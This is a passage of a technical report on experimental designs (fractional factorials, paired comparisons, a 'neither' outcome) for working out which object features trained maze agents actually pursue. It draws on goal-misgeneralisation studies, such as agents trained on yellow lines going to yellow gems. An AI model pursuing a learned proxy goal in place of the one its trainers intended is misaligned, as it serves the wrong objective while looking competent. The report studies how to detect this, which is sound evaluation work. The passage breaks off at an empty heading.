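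Some designs cannot have all their shortest words negative. The resolution IV quarter fraction of six features has three four-letter words, I = ABCE = BCDF = ADEF. Each word is the product of the other two, so at least one must be positive. With all three positive, 12 of the 20 triples merge, in three groups of four. With ABCE and BCDF negative, only the four triples inside ADEF merge.

### Goals that are not conjunctions

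A fraction that separates every conjunction can still mislead the tester if the goal is something else.

For either-or goals, the effect of a word's sign depends on the word's length. Exchanging + and − for every feature turns conjunctions into either-or patterns and reverses the sign of odd-length words but not even-length words. With three-letter words, the tester therefore has to choose which kind of goal the sign will favour. With the four-letter word ABCD, the negative sign is better for both kinds. I = −ABCD separates the four either-or goals of three features, which I = ABCD merges.

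An exclusive-or goal depends on whether two features match. An agent that goes only to yellow lines and red gems has such a goal, and its responses show an interaction but no main effects. In the half with I = ABC, where AB = C, this agent is indistinguishable from one that wants the corner. In the half with I = ABCD, where AB = CD, it is indistinguishable from one that goes to the object when position and count match, and the tester has no main effects to help choose between the two pairs. In the half with I = −ABCD, where AB = −CD, these two agents respond in opposite ways in every run.

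Aliased interactions can also cancel, which makes an agent look additive. Suppose an agent pursues yellow lines in half the episodes, and in the other half pursues any object that is in the corner or alone. Its response is

1/2 + (A + B + C + D)/8 + AB/8 − CD/8

With I = ABCD, the last two terms cancel in every run, so the tester sees four equal main effects and no sign of an interaction. With I = −ABCD, they add up to AB/4, which the tester can detect.

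The complementary half has the opposite weakness, but the training combination reveals it. If the agent divides its episodes equally between yellow lines and single objects in the corner, its two interactions are both 1/8 and cancel when I = −ABCD. The additive equation that fits those eight runs predicts a response of 1/4 + 4/8 = 0.75 in the training combination, but the agent goes every time.

### Can analysis separate aliases without more runs?

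Wu argues, against the common view, that aliased effects can be separated without more runs. The method replaces some main effects and interactions with conditional main effects, such as the effect of colour among lines only, written (A|B+). For the agent that pursues "colour and shape", this effect is 0.80. Some pairs of conditional main effects are not orthogonal, and Wu uses this to choose between explanations that the usual columns cannot separate.

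In one of Wu's examples, a filtration experiment with I = ABCD, the usual analysis found five significant effects: A, C, D, AD and DB. Replacing A and AD with (A|D+), and D and DB with (D|B−), reduced the five effects to three, with a similar fit. The new description is also easier to interpret, since (D|B−) means the stirring rate matters only when the formaldehyde concentration is low.

This method suits a conjunctive goal in the half fraction with I = ABCD. For the agent that pursues "colour and shape", the estimates for A, B and AB = CD are equal. The tester can describe them with two terms, the main effect of shape and the effect of colour among lines. Attributing the interaction to position and count would take three terms, so the shorter description identifies the right pair. But both explanations fit the eight responses exactly, so the choice between them depends on assuming that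 the simpler one is true.

In the half with I = ABC, the assumption does not help. The estimates for colour, shape and position are equal, and any two of the three features give an equally short description of them, so the tester has to choose the other half before running the test.

### When each type of alias is tolerable

A tester who suspects a conjunction cannot tolerate an alias by assuming that its interaction is negligible, but can rely on a conjunction's effects appearing together. For example, in the resolution V half fraction of five features, an agent that requires position, count and size shows a false interaction between colour and shape. The main effects and two-way interactions of position, count and size reveal that this false interaction comes from the conjunction of those three features.

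The table applies to tests that include the training combination, either in the fraction or as an added run. Its entries are derived here from the patterns and examples above, except for the standard assumption in the first row.

| Alias | When it is tolerable | Assumption | Goals that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect with two-way interaction, positive word (C = AB) | The tester wants to compare the main effects of separate features | Two-way interactions are negligible | Conjunctions, either-or goals and exclusive-or goals all create false main effects; an equal-weight additive goal can look like a conjunction |
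| Main effect with two-way interaction, negative word (C = −AB) | The tester wants to know which one or two features a conjunction requires | The agent has a single conjunctive goal, and every three-letter word is negative | Either-or goals of different pairs can merge |
| Two-way with two-way interaction (AB = CD or AB = −CD) | Both features of one pair have main effects, and those of the other pair do not | Strong heredity, with only one of the pairs interacting | Exclusive-or goals have no main effects; with AB = CD, a mixture of a conjunction and an either-or goal can look additive |
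| Two-way with three-way interaction (AB = CDE) | The goal requires at most three features | The agent has a single conjunctive goal | An exclusive-or goal that depends on whether an even number of C, D and E have changed looks like one that depends on whether A and B match |

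## How large have interactions been in real experiments?

Many aliases are tolerable only if interactions are negligible or occur only between features that also have main effects. Engineers have published enough full factorial experiments to check how often these conditions hold. The evidence on trained agents is newer and comes from only a few kinds of task.

### Main effects and interactions in 113 engineering responses

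*System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) collected 46 experiments from journals and textbooks in fields such as chemistry, materials and manufacturing. Each experiment tested every combination of its two-level factors, so each interaction could be estimated separately. Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 113 responses in total. All but eight of the responses came from experiments with three or four factors.

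Li used Lenth's method to decide which effects were real. The method estimates the noise from the typical size of the effects in the same experiment. Effects above a threshold based on that estimate count as active.

| | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interactions | Four-way interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible effects | 410 | 569 | 383 | 141 |
| Active effects | 170 | 63 | 26 | 4 |
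| Share active | 41% | 11% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

(Li's commentary also gives lower shares, 7.4% for two-way interactions and 2.2% for three-way ones, but the counts support the figures in the table.)

Li also compared effect sizes, after rescaling every response to run from 0 to 100. The median main effect was about four times the median two-way interaction, which was more than twice the median three-way interaction. In a conjunctive goal, all three would be equal in size. Hierarchy therefore describes the typical engineering experiment, but many interactions were larger than the median main effect, and Li advises caution in applying hierarchy. If 6.8% of three-way interactions are active, an experiment with seven factors, which has 35 such interactions, would have two or three active ones.

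The data supported heredity more strongly. The next table shows how often a two-way interaction was active, depending on whether the main effects of its two factors were active. The counts were calculated for this report from Li's percentages and totals.

| Factors with active main effects | Interactions active | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| both | 33% | 53 of 160 |
| one | 4.5% | 9 of 201 |
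| neither | 0.48% | 1 of 208 |

About 84% of the active two-way interactions satisfied strong heredity, and all but one satisfied at least weak heredity. Three-way interactions followed the same pattern less sharply. Of these, 15% were active when all three factors had active main effects, and 1.2% were active when none did.

These rates support the usual way of choosing between two aliased interactions. If colour and shape have active main effects and position and count do not, the colour-shape interaction is about 70 times as likely to be active as the position-count interaction. But two thirds of the pairs in which both main effects were active had no active interaction, so two active main effects are weak evidence that an interaction exists.

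### A clutch that breaks strong heredity

Strong heredity can fail badly in a single system, as one of the experiments shows. Lloyd, an engineer, measured drag in a disengaged clutch, crossing seven factors in 128 runs. In Li's analysis, five main effects, nine two-way interactions and seven higher-order interactions were active.

The main effect of the grooving on the friction material was only 0.067 foot-pounds, compared with 3.01 for rotation speed. Yet five of the nine active two-way interactions involved grooving. Its interaction with speed was −0.914, so changing the grooving raised the drag by about 0.98 at one speed and lowered it by about 0.85 at the other, and these changes nearly cancel in the average. Anyone who used strong heredity to choose between aliases would have dismissed grooving, although its effect at either speed was more than half the size of some active main effects.

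These five interactions are more than half of the roughly nine in the whole collection that satisfied only weak heredity. The assumption can therefore fail repeatedly in one experiment even when its failure rate across many experiments is low.

Li also found that most active two-way interactions are synergistic, meaning they add to the gain when an experimenter sets each factor according to its main effect to raise the response. The product of the two main effects and their interaction is then positive, as it is for a conjunction but not for an either-or goal. All four of the clutch's interactions between factors with active main effects have this sign.

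Part of this comes from the scale on which the response is measured. When Li took logarithms of the drag, the number of active two-way interactions rose from nine to twelve. Six of the twelve were between factors with active main effects, and only three of those six were synergistic.

### Do these rates apply to agents?

Li points out that experimenters often run a full factorial experiment only after a smaller screening experiment has removed the inactive factors. The published experiments may therefore contain more active effects of every kind than a first test of an unfamiliar system would.

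The choice of levels probably matters more. People who know a manufacturing process well often adjust it by modest amounts around settings that already work, and the smoothness argument for hierarchy is strongest for such changes. The engineering data therefore provide little evidence about how often hierarchy holds for changes that switch a property on or off, such as turning a yellow line red.

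Lenth's method can also miss the kind of agent that testers worry about, such as one that requires all three features in a three-feature crossing. That agent's seven effects are equal, apart from noise. The method estimates the noise as 1.5 times the median size of the effects and sets the threshold at a multiple of that estimate, so every effect falls below the threshold and the method finds none active. If the crossing includes a fourth feature that the agent ignores, eight of the fifteen effects are close to zero, so the median is too, and the method works again.

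### How well do additive values describe maze agents?

Brown and Young provide data on agents themselves. They crossed four colours with six shapes to make 24 test objects, which form 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes on each pair for each of 298 agents. They had trained the agents in one or two stages, with a single goal object per stage.

Their main model is additive. Each colour and each shape has a value, and the value v of an object is the sum of the two. If a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

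e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for the possibility that the agent reaches neither. For example, if a has a value of 2 and b a value of 1, the agent should reach a first in 67% of episodes, b in 24% and neither in 9%. An interaction between colour and shape would mean that an object's value is more or less than the sum of the separate values of its colour and shape.

Brown and Young use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictions are from the observed behaviour. For one pair of objects, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the three outcomes, where p is the observed share of an outcome and q is its predicted probability. The loss is the average of this divergence over all agents and pairs, and would be zero for perfect predictions.

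| Model | Fitted parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Additive values, fitted to each agent's behaviour | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| A free value for each object, fitted to each agent's behaviour | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

The last model allows any interaction between colour and shape, so its loss is the lowest that any model of this form can reach with one fixed value per object. Additive values capture most of the possible improvement over equal probabilities:

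(0.3679 − 0.1247)/(0.3679 − 0.0921) = 0.2432/0.2758 ≈ 88%

Interactions between colour and shape can add the remaining 12%. The free fit would have a somewhat lower loss even without interactions, because it uses 24 parameters per agent instead of 10. One of the 10 is redundant, since adding a constant to every colour's value and subtracting it from every shape's value changes nothing. The free fit therefore has 15 extra parameters, which correspond exactly to the interactions. If the additive model were correct and the episodes were independent, 15 unnecessary parameters would lower the loss by about 15/(2 × 27,600) ≈ 0.0003, given 27,600 episodes per agent. The actual difference is 0.0326, so overfitting probably explains little of it, and at least some of the agents seem to have real interactions.

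If an agent valued red crosses and was indifferent to the other 23 objects, the main effects of colour and shape would account for only 35% of the variation in its values. The 88% figure measures loss rather than variance, so the two percentages are not on the same scale, but a population made up mostly of such agents would be unlikely to produce a figure that high.

### What the 88% leaves open

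In this model, values add on the log-odds scale, so responses measured as shares of episodes need not be additive. A fractional test that records those shares could find sizeable interactions even if the model fits the agent perfectly.

The figure is also an average over 298 agents, so a few of them could be strongly conjunctive. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, but the result for any single history could still depend on the random seed, as it did for Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

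The most serious limit is that none of the training tasks required agents to use both colour and shape. Each stage had one goal object and at most one distractor, an object that earned no reward. A distractor always differed from the goal in colour or shape, so an agent could succeed by using that feature alone. With no distractor, it could succeed by going to whatever object was there. The results therefore show what agents learn when they don't need a goal that combines the two features.

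Agents in this position may even learn less about a second feature, because there is little pressure to learn it once the first is enough to earn the reward. When the goals of two successive stages shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more strongly. But they valued the second goal's new feature much less than agents did when their two goals had nothing in common.

### Do pairwise terms improve the predictions?

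Brown and Young also tried to predict each agent's values from its training history alone, using one small set of parameters for all 298 agents. In the simplest version, the diagonal model, training on a goal changes only the values of that goal's features. The second column of losses is for agents they left out when fitting the parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Loss, all agents | Loss, agents left out |
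|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.1786 |
| Diagonal with pairwise terms | 67 | 0.1605 | 0.1637 |
| Additive, with effects of one feature on another's value | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1532 |

Pairwise terms reduce the loss of the diagonal model by about 9%, and the gain is nearly as large for agents left out of the fit. This is some evidence for interactions. But the additive model in the last row does better without pairwise terms. It allows training on one feature to change the value of another, so an agent trained on crosses may come to dislike rings. To limit the number of parameters, Brown and Young did not combine the two extensions, so it is unclear whether pairwise terms would improve the better model.

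The gain from pairwise terms also depends on the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Without those episodes, the model with pairwise terms has a higher loss than the diagonal model (0.0856 against 0.0823), although it identifies the preferred object in slightly more pairs (77% against 75%). Pairwise terms thus seem to help mainly in predicting whether an agent goes to any object at all, which is what a test with a single kind of object measures.

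### Agents rewarded for a combination of features

Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments*, trained agents on a task that rewards combinations of attributes. An agent in a simulated room receives an instruction such as "few yellow cubes" and must go to whichever of four groups of objects matches it. The first word specifies either the number of objects or how near they are to a figure in the room, and the other words specify colour and shape. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the right group and loses 3 for reaching a wrong one.

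The researchers used 160 of the 200 possible instructions for training and kept 40 for testing. They stopped training once the agents succeeded in 80% of episodes. On the 40 new combinations, the agents succeeded between 76% and 79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. What they had learned about each word carried over to new combinations with little loss.

This does not show that they used colour and shape together. One of the three wrong groups fits the first word of the instruction but has a random colour and shape. Another has the right colour and shape but a random first word, and the third is random in every respect. An agent that ignores shape could mistake the first wrong group for the correct one only if the colour happens to be right, which is true of 4 of the 24 other combinations of colour and shape. If all 24 are equally likely, this agent would succeed in about 90% of episodes,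 which is more than the trained agents achieved.

To reach 80%, however, an agent had to combine number or nearness with at least one of colour and shape. An agent that ignored the first word could not distinguish the right group from the second wrong one, so it would succeed at most about half the time, as would an agent that used only the first word. Lin and colleagues report overall success rates, not which wrong groups the agents chose, so the results do not show which features each agent used.

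In a harder version, the instructions describe two sets of objects, as in "a black cube above many red prisms". One wrong answer there is a red prism above many black cubes, which has the same colours and shapes in a different arrangement. An agent previously trained on simpler instructions succeeded in 53% of episodes, which is well above chance but is again an average over different kinds of wrong answer.

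*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated task in which a robot arm must remember both the shape and the colour of an object. The robot sees the object, which then disappears. Several objects with different combinations of shape and colour appear, and the robot has to touch the one that matches. With three shapes and two colours, a robot that remembered only the colour would be right a third of the time, and one that remembered only the shape would be right half the time.

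Five methods that learned from recorded camera images succeeded in 4% to 14% of episodes, below the 17% expected from touching one of the six objects at random. The robots they trained had not reliably learned to use even one feature. Cherepanov and colleagues designed the task to test memory, and an agent with full information about the simulation solved it every time. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether agents can learn a conjunctive goal.

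Large interactions can also arise without any reward for a combination. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, a 2026 paper on robot picking, describes a policy that learned to pick up objects on instruction, with each object appearing in only three regions of the workspace. When the researchers put the objects in two other regions, success fell from 44% to 0%. The policy still grasped objects fairly often, but it no longer reliably approached the one named in the instruction. It had seen every object and every region in training, but not in these combinations, so the failure is an interaction between the two. The policy followed language instructions, so it is not directly comparable with an agent that has one fixed goal, but the result is a reason not to assume that position and appearance act separately.

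Even perfect success on the tasks that reward combinations would not prove that an agent has a conjunctive goal, because the matching object is always present and an agent with additive values would also choose it. If each matching feature adds 1 to an object's value, the object that matches in every feature has the highest value, so an agent that always takes the most valuable object never makes a mistake. An experimenter can distinguish additive values from a conjunctive goal only when the best available object is a partial match.

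Some evidence suggests that partial matches attract attention in vision-language models, which process images and text. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), researchers had a model search scenes for an object with a particular colour and shape. The model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared one feature with the target, rather than to those that shared none. The researchers attribute this to overlapping representations, in which a red line and a yellow line are partly encoded in the same way. A separate code for each combination would avoid the interference. If an agent's network encodes objects in this overlapping way, the agent may go to yellow gems and red lines even after training that rewarded only yellow lines, though attending to an object is not the same as choosing it.

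## What changes when the agent chooses between two objects?

A test with one kind of object in the maze measures how often the agent goes to it. Many published goal tests instead put two different objects in the maze and record which one the agent reaches first. This changes which effects the tester can estimate.

### A yellow gem against a red line

In an early example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in randomly generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line was placed at random, so its position gave no clue. They then put the trained agent in mazes with two randomly placed objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went to the gem. It did so 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding the occasions when it had to pass through the red line to get there. They concluded that the agent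 had generalised by colour rather than by shape.

With about 100 trials, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so chance does not explain the result. The exclusion removes one kind of accidental contact, but the paper mentions no matching exclusion for mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line. An agent with no preference might therefore score somewhat above 50%, though probably far below 89%.

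Ramanauskas and Şimşek handled accidental contact differently when they repeated the test in smaller mazes. They removed the dead ends so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Some accidental contact remained, so they counted going to an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

### Only differences in value affect the choice

Suppose that each object has a value to the agent, which depends on colour and shape:

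v = c₀ + c_A·A + c_B·B + c_AB·AB

The coefficients are written c instead of b because they describe values, not responses. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to their 276 pairs, the log-odds of reaching one object rather than the other are the difference between the two values. For the yellow gem, A is +1 and B is −1. For the red line, A is −1 and B is +1. The difference is

v(gem) − v(line) = (c₀ + c_A − c_B − c_AB) − (c₀ − c_A + c_B − c_AB) = 2c_A − 2c_B

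The product AB is −1 for both objects, so the interaction cancels and the result is compatible with any value of c_AB. A share of 89% corresponds to log-odds of about 2.1, which makes c_A larger than c_B by about 1.05.

Here are two invented agents that would behave almost exactly like the one in the experiment:

| Object | Value to an additive agent | Value to an agent with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
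| yellow line | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| yellow gem | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| red line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| red gem | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both agents choose the gem over the red line 88% of the time. But c_AB is 0 for the first agent and 1.25 for the second, which values a yellow line far more than the sum of the separate effects of its colour and shape.

An agent that pursues only yellow lines gives the gem and the red line the same low value, so it should be indifferent or go to neither. The 89% result is evidence against this exact conjunction of yellow and line. A result near 50% would not be evidence for the conjunction, because an additive agent with equal weights and an agent that goes to anything yellow or any line would also be indifferent.

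Speed can help tell these cases apart. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who trace much of the apparent colour preference to the colour channel an agent relies on, found that several agents with no preference between the gem and the red line still reached an object efficiently. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. An agent that wanted neither object would have had no reason to reach one so quickly, so these agents probably did not have an exact conjunctive goal.

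All of this assumes that choices follow a single value for each object. Brown and Young tested the assumption by fitting one score per object to three quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in about 90% of the held-out pairs that were not near-ties. The assumption is a good approximation for their agents, but not exact.

### Exact opposites cancel every two-way interaction

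The same cancellation happens with more features. A product of features cancels if the two objects differ in an even number of those features, because the product then has the same sign for both. If they differ in an odd number, the product has opposite signs and its coefficient stays in the difference.

When a tester pairs each object with its exact opposite, every feature differs between the two. Main effects and three-way interactions change sign from one object to the other, so they remain in the comparison. Two-way and four-way interactions are the same for both objects, so they cancel.

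*Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (Nyarko and Schwabe, 2018) derives formulas for how much information each kind of pair provides. Each percentage below is the share of pairs in which a given effect remains when there are four features. The percentages for main effects and for two-way and three-way interactions come from the paper's formulas, and the four-way column follows from the odd-and-even rule.

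| Features that differ | Number of pairs | Main effect | Two-way interaction | Three-way interaction | Four-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 48 | 50% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 32 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The cancellation is useful to a tester who only wants main effects. Manna (2015), in *Optimal two-level choice designs for the main effects and specified interaction effects*, shows how to estimate main effects when two-way interactions may be present but higher ones are not. For four features, four pairs are enough. With signs in the order colour, shape, position, count, one such set is

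- ++++ against −−−−
- ++−− against −−++
- +−+− against −+−+
- +−−+ against −++−

An agent that pursues "colour and shape" would choose the yellow line in the first two pairs and have no preference in the other two, which each offer a yellow gem and a red line. An additive agent that gives colour and shape equal weight would behave the same way. The design keeps the interaction from biasing the estimates of the main effects, but it does so by making the interaction undetectable.

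### Pairs that reveal the interaction

To detect the interaction, the tester has to keep one of the two features the same in both objects. A yellow line against a yellow gem (++ against +−) gives

v(yellow line) − v(yellow gem) = 2c_B + 2c_AB

and a red line against a red gem (−+ against −−) gives

v(red line) − v(red gem) = 2c_B − 2c_AB

Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 4c_AB. This is the same comparison as in a test with single objects.

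The table shows all six pairs of the four objects, with position and count held constant. "First" means the agent prefers the first object in the pair.

| Pair | Difference in value | Colour and shape | Additive, equal weights | Colour or shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line, red gem | 2c_A + 2c_B | first | first | first |
| yellow gem, red line | 2c_A − 2c_B | no preference | no preference | no preference |
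| yellow line, yellow gem | 2c_B + 2c_AB | first | first | no preference |
| red line, red gem | 2c_B − 2c_AB | no preference | first | first |
| yellow line, red line | 2c_A + 2c_AB | first | first | no preference |
| yellow gem, red gem | 2c_A − 2c_AB | no preference | first | first |

The first two pairs are exact opposites and cannot separate the three goals. Each of the other four pairs rules out at least one goal.

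These pairs also distinguish the two invented agents that choose the gem over the red line 88% of the time. The additive agent chooses the line over the gem in 62% of episodes, whether both objects are yellow or both are red. The agent with the interaction chooses the line in more than 99% of episodes when both are yellow, but in only 62% when both are red. Its log-odds of choosing the line are 5.5 and 0.5, so its c_AB is (5.5 − 0.5)/4 = 1.25.

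In practice, the tester would probably underestimate an interaction this strong. If accidental contact means that even a full preference shows up in at most 80% of choices, as in the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the observed log-odds cannot exceed about 1.4. The contrast between the yellow pair and the red pair would still be visible, but the estimate of its size would be unreliable.

### From 120 pairs to 28

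Four features make 16 objects, and 16 objects make 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. A half-fraction has 8 objects and 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. At 100 episodes per pair, that is 12,000 episodes against 2,800. (Both objects are in the top right corner in 28 of the 120 pairs, so the tester would have to define the corner as a small area instead of a single square.)

The aliases remain when the agent chooses between two objects. In the half with I = ABCD, the products AB and CD are equal for every object, so their differences between any two objects are also equal. The eight objects' values have only seven independent differences, which correspond to the same seven alias sets as when the agent sees one kind of object at a time. Testing all 28 pairs gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the effects in each set, but it can't separate those effects.

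This half also lacks the most direct comparisons, those that change one feature such as shape alone, because any two of its objects differ in two or four features. A tester who suspects that only colour and shape matter would do better to hold position and count at their training levels and run the six pairs in the table above. The tester could then estimate both main effects and the interaction, but the results would not show whether position or count also matters.

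### What the theory of choice designs adds

Researchers in marketing, transport and health economics have long studied how to choose such comparisons, because they ask people to pick between products or services described by several features. Nyarko and Schwabe prove that the best pairs depend on which effects the researcher wants to estimate. The two options should differ in every feature for main effects, and also for three-way interactions when there are four or more features. For two-way interactions, they should differ in about half of the features.

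No single set of pairs is best for all three kinds of effect, so Nyarko and Schwabe look for the mixture that minimises the joint uncertainty about all the coefficients (D-optimality). With four features, one seventh of the choices in this mixture are between exact opposites and six sevenths are between objects that differ in two features. There are 8 pairs of the first kind and 48 of the second, so the tester can achieve the mixture by running all 56 equally often. These are all the pairs in which both objects come from the same half, 28 from I = ABCD and 28 from I = −ABCD. A tester who has run the pairs in one half can therefore complete the optimal design by running those in the other.

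Much of this research aims to reduce the number of questions. In *Optimal and Near-Optimal Pairs for the Estimation of Effects*, Street and Burgess construct much smaller sets of pairs than many earlier designs for estimating main effects and two-way interactions. Even so, according to Manna, an optimal design covering all the two-way interactions of four features takes 80 pairs. Manna instead decides in advance which interactions matter and offers more than two options at a time. Four choices among four objects are then enough to estimate all the main effects and the interactions that involve one chosen feature.

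If colour is the chosen feature, each set contains an object, its exact opposite, and both of these in the other colour. For example, one set contains a single yellow line in the corner, three red gems elsewhere, a single red line in the corner and three yellow gems elsewhere. The product of colour and shape is + for the first two options and − for the last two, so that interaction affects the choice. But the product of shape and position is the same for all four options within each set, so that interaction can't affect the choice. An agent that pursued lines in the corner, whatever their colour, would therefore seem to have separate interests in lines and in the corner. The saving is safe only if the tester is right that colour is part of the conjunction.

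Two assumptions behind these designs fit trained agents poorly. The first is that respondents tire, so the number of questions should be kept small. An agent does not tire, and 120 pairs is fewer than Brown and Young ran for each of their agents. The second is that all the options are equally attractive. Manna assumes this when calculating which design is optimal, as do Nyarko and Schwabe. In the model used here, the information in one choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first object. This is 0.25 when the agent is indifferent and about 0.01 when it chooses one object 99% of the time. An agent with a strong goal will strongly prefer one object in many pairs, so a design that is optimal for equally attractive options may be far from optimal for that agent.

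### Why "neither" has to be an outcome

An agent that pursues objects with both the right colour and the right shape, here yellow lines, often has no such object to choose. Of the 120 pairs, 48 include one yellow line, 6 include two, and 66 include none. The agent's behaviour in those 66 pairs is some of the best evidence about its goal, but only if the tester records when it goes to neither object.

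Take three agents that all give a yellow line a value of 3 and a red gem a value of −3. They differ only in how much they value a yellow gem or a red line, which is −3 for the conjunctive agent, 0 for the additive agent and 3 for the either-or agent. Brown and Young's model gives "neither" a fixed value of zero. In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, it predicts:

| Goal | Gem | Line | Neither | Gem's share when the agent reaches an object |
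|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour and shape | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% | 50% |
| additive, equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| colour or shape | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% |

A tester who discarded the episodes without a choice would see the same 50% for all three agents. With those episodes included, the gem-against-line test separates the agents easily.

This works because "neither" provides a fixed point from which to measure each object's value, and not just the difference between two values. The logarithm of an object's share divided by the share of "neither" is the value of that object. The tester can then add up the values in each pair of exact opposites:

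- v(yellow line) + v(red gem) = 2c₀ + 2c_AB
- v(yellow gem) + v(red line) = 2c₀ − 2c_AB

The difference between the sums is 4c_AB, so a tester can use two pairs of exact opposites to detect an interaction that cancels out of the relative choice within each pair. However, all three agents would reach the red gem in only about 0.2% of episodes when a yellow line is also present, so a tester could estimate the gem's value more easily by putting it in a maze on its own.

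Brown and Young included "no goal" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so each object's score reflects both how often the agent pursues it at all and how it compares with other objects.

Designers of choice experiments face the same issue when people like none of the options. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006) point out that a "no-choice" answer doesn't show which of the available options is more attractive. They propose asking twice, first for a forced choice and then for a choice that includes "none". The lost information matters less to a tester who suspects a conjunction, because the main question is then whether a partial match attracts the agent at all.

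Letting the agent choose neither object need not complicate the choice of pairs. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2008), in *Models and optimal designs for conjoint choice experiments including a no-choice option*, compared designs that took the no-choice option into account with one that ignored it. The difference in accuracy was marginal as long as the model used in the analysis matched the process that produced the choices. That condition may fail if an agent first decides whether to pursue anything and then which object to pursue. A nested model, which treats these decisions as separate stages, would suit such an agent better. Goos, Vermeulen and Vandebroek (2010), in *D-optimal conjoint choice designs with no-choice options for a nested logit model*, derived designs for that case and calculated how much information is lost by including the no-choice option.

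In a maze, the meaning of "neither" also depends on the time limit. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that even an agent moving at random usually reaches an object before the episode ends. With a long limit, a wandering conjunctive agent would seem to choose between the gem and the red line at random. A shorter limit reduces this problem. If a random agent takes 96 steps on average to reach an object, with the same chance at every step, about four fifths of its episodes would still be unfinished after 20 steps. Most trained agents would have arrived by then.

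An agent can also reach neither object because it gets stuck, as Langosco and colleagues' agent sometimes did. From mazes that contain the training object, which should attract the agent under any of the suspected goals, the tester can estimate how often this happens. If the agent reaches nothing in 5% of those mazes but in 90% of mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, getting stuck is unlikely to explain the difference.

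## Can colour, shape, position and count be varied as clean factors?

An alias table covers only the features the tester set. If moving the object also makes the route to it longer, column C measures position and route length together, and no word in the defining relation shows this. Running the other half to complete all sixteen combinations does not help, because the route is longer in every run with C at −. The tester can only find such side effects by examining the environment and adding control runs.

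### Colour reaches the agent as three channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) provide the most detailed evidence on colour and shape. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes, which was possible because their 5 × 5 mazes cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes.

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. Changing a yellow line to red therefore removes only the green half of its colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a line in a new colour:

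| New colour of the line | Channels it shares with yellow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem |
| green | green | many agents preferred the line, others the gem |
| blue | none | some agents lost the ability to reach either object efficiently |

A tester who used only red would have concluded that these agents follow colour, while one who used only green would have found many that seem to follow shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent learns to detect the goal through a particular channel, and that the choice is arbitrary. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks identical to the yellow line used in training.

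The mazes also had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, so some lines stood out more than others. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

The channel explanation is incomplete, though. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape probably also mattered to it. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel on black. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralisation and could not explain why about half of these agents pursued a yellow line over a red gem while the other half did the opposite.

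Results from other agents are little help in choosing a colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and found several behaviours that each appeared in only one agent. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The tester should therefore try at least two changed colours on the agent being tested, and compare each with the background in every colour channel.

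### Changing the shape can make the object disappear

In the original mazes, the game reduced a 512 × 512 image to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In the largest mazes, each square shrank to two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 mazes, the reduction made the line completely invisible about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The yellow gem was also a slightly different shade from the yellow line. Changing the shape therefore also changed visibility and colour.

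As a rough calculation, suppose the gem and the line disappear independently, and the agent goes to the only object it can see, or to either at random if it sees neither. An agent with no preference would then choose the gem in 65% of mazes. An agent that always prefers lines would choose the gem in 45%, and one that always prefers gems would choose it in 85%. The 89% in the original yellow-gem test still points to a preference for the gem, but an indifferent agent would not have scored 50%.

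As a control, the tester can count the object's pixels in each channel of the reduced image that the agent receives, and replace any maze where they are missing. Brown and Young avoided the problem by drawing each square at 16 × 16 pixels and giving the agent the image at that size. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both shapes in identical pure colours.

### Moving the object changes the distance to it

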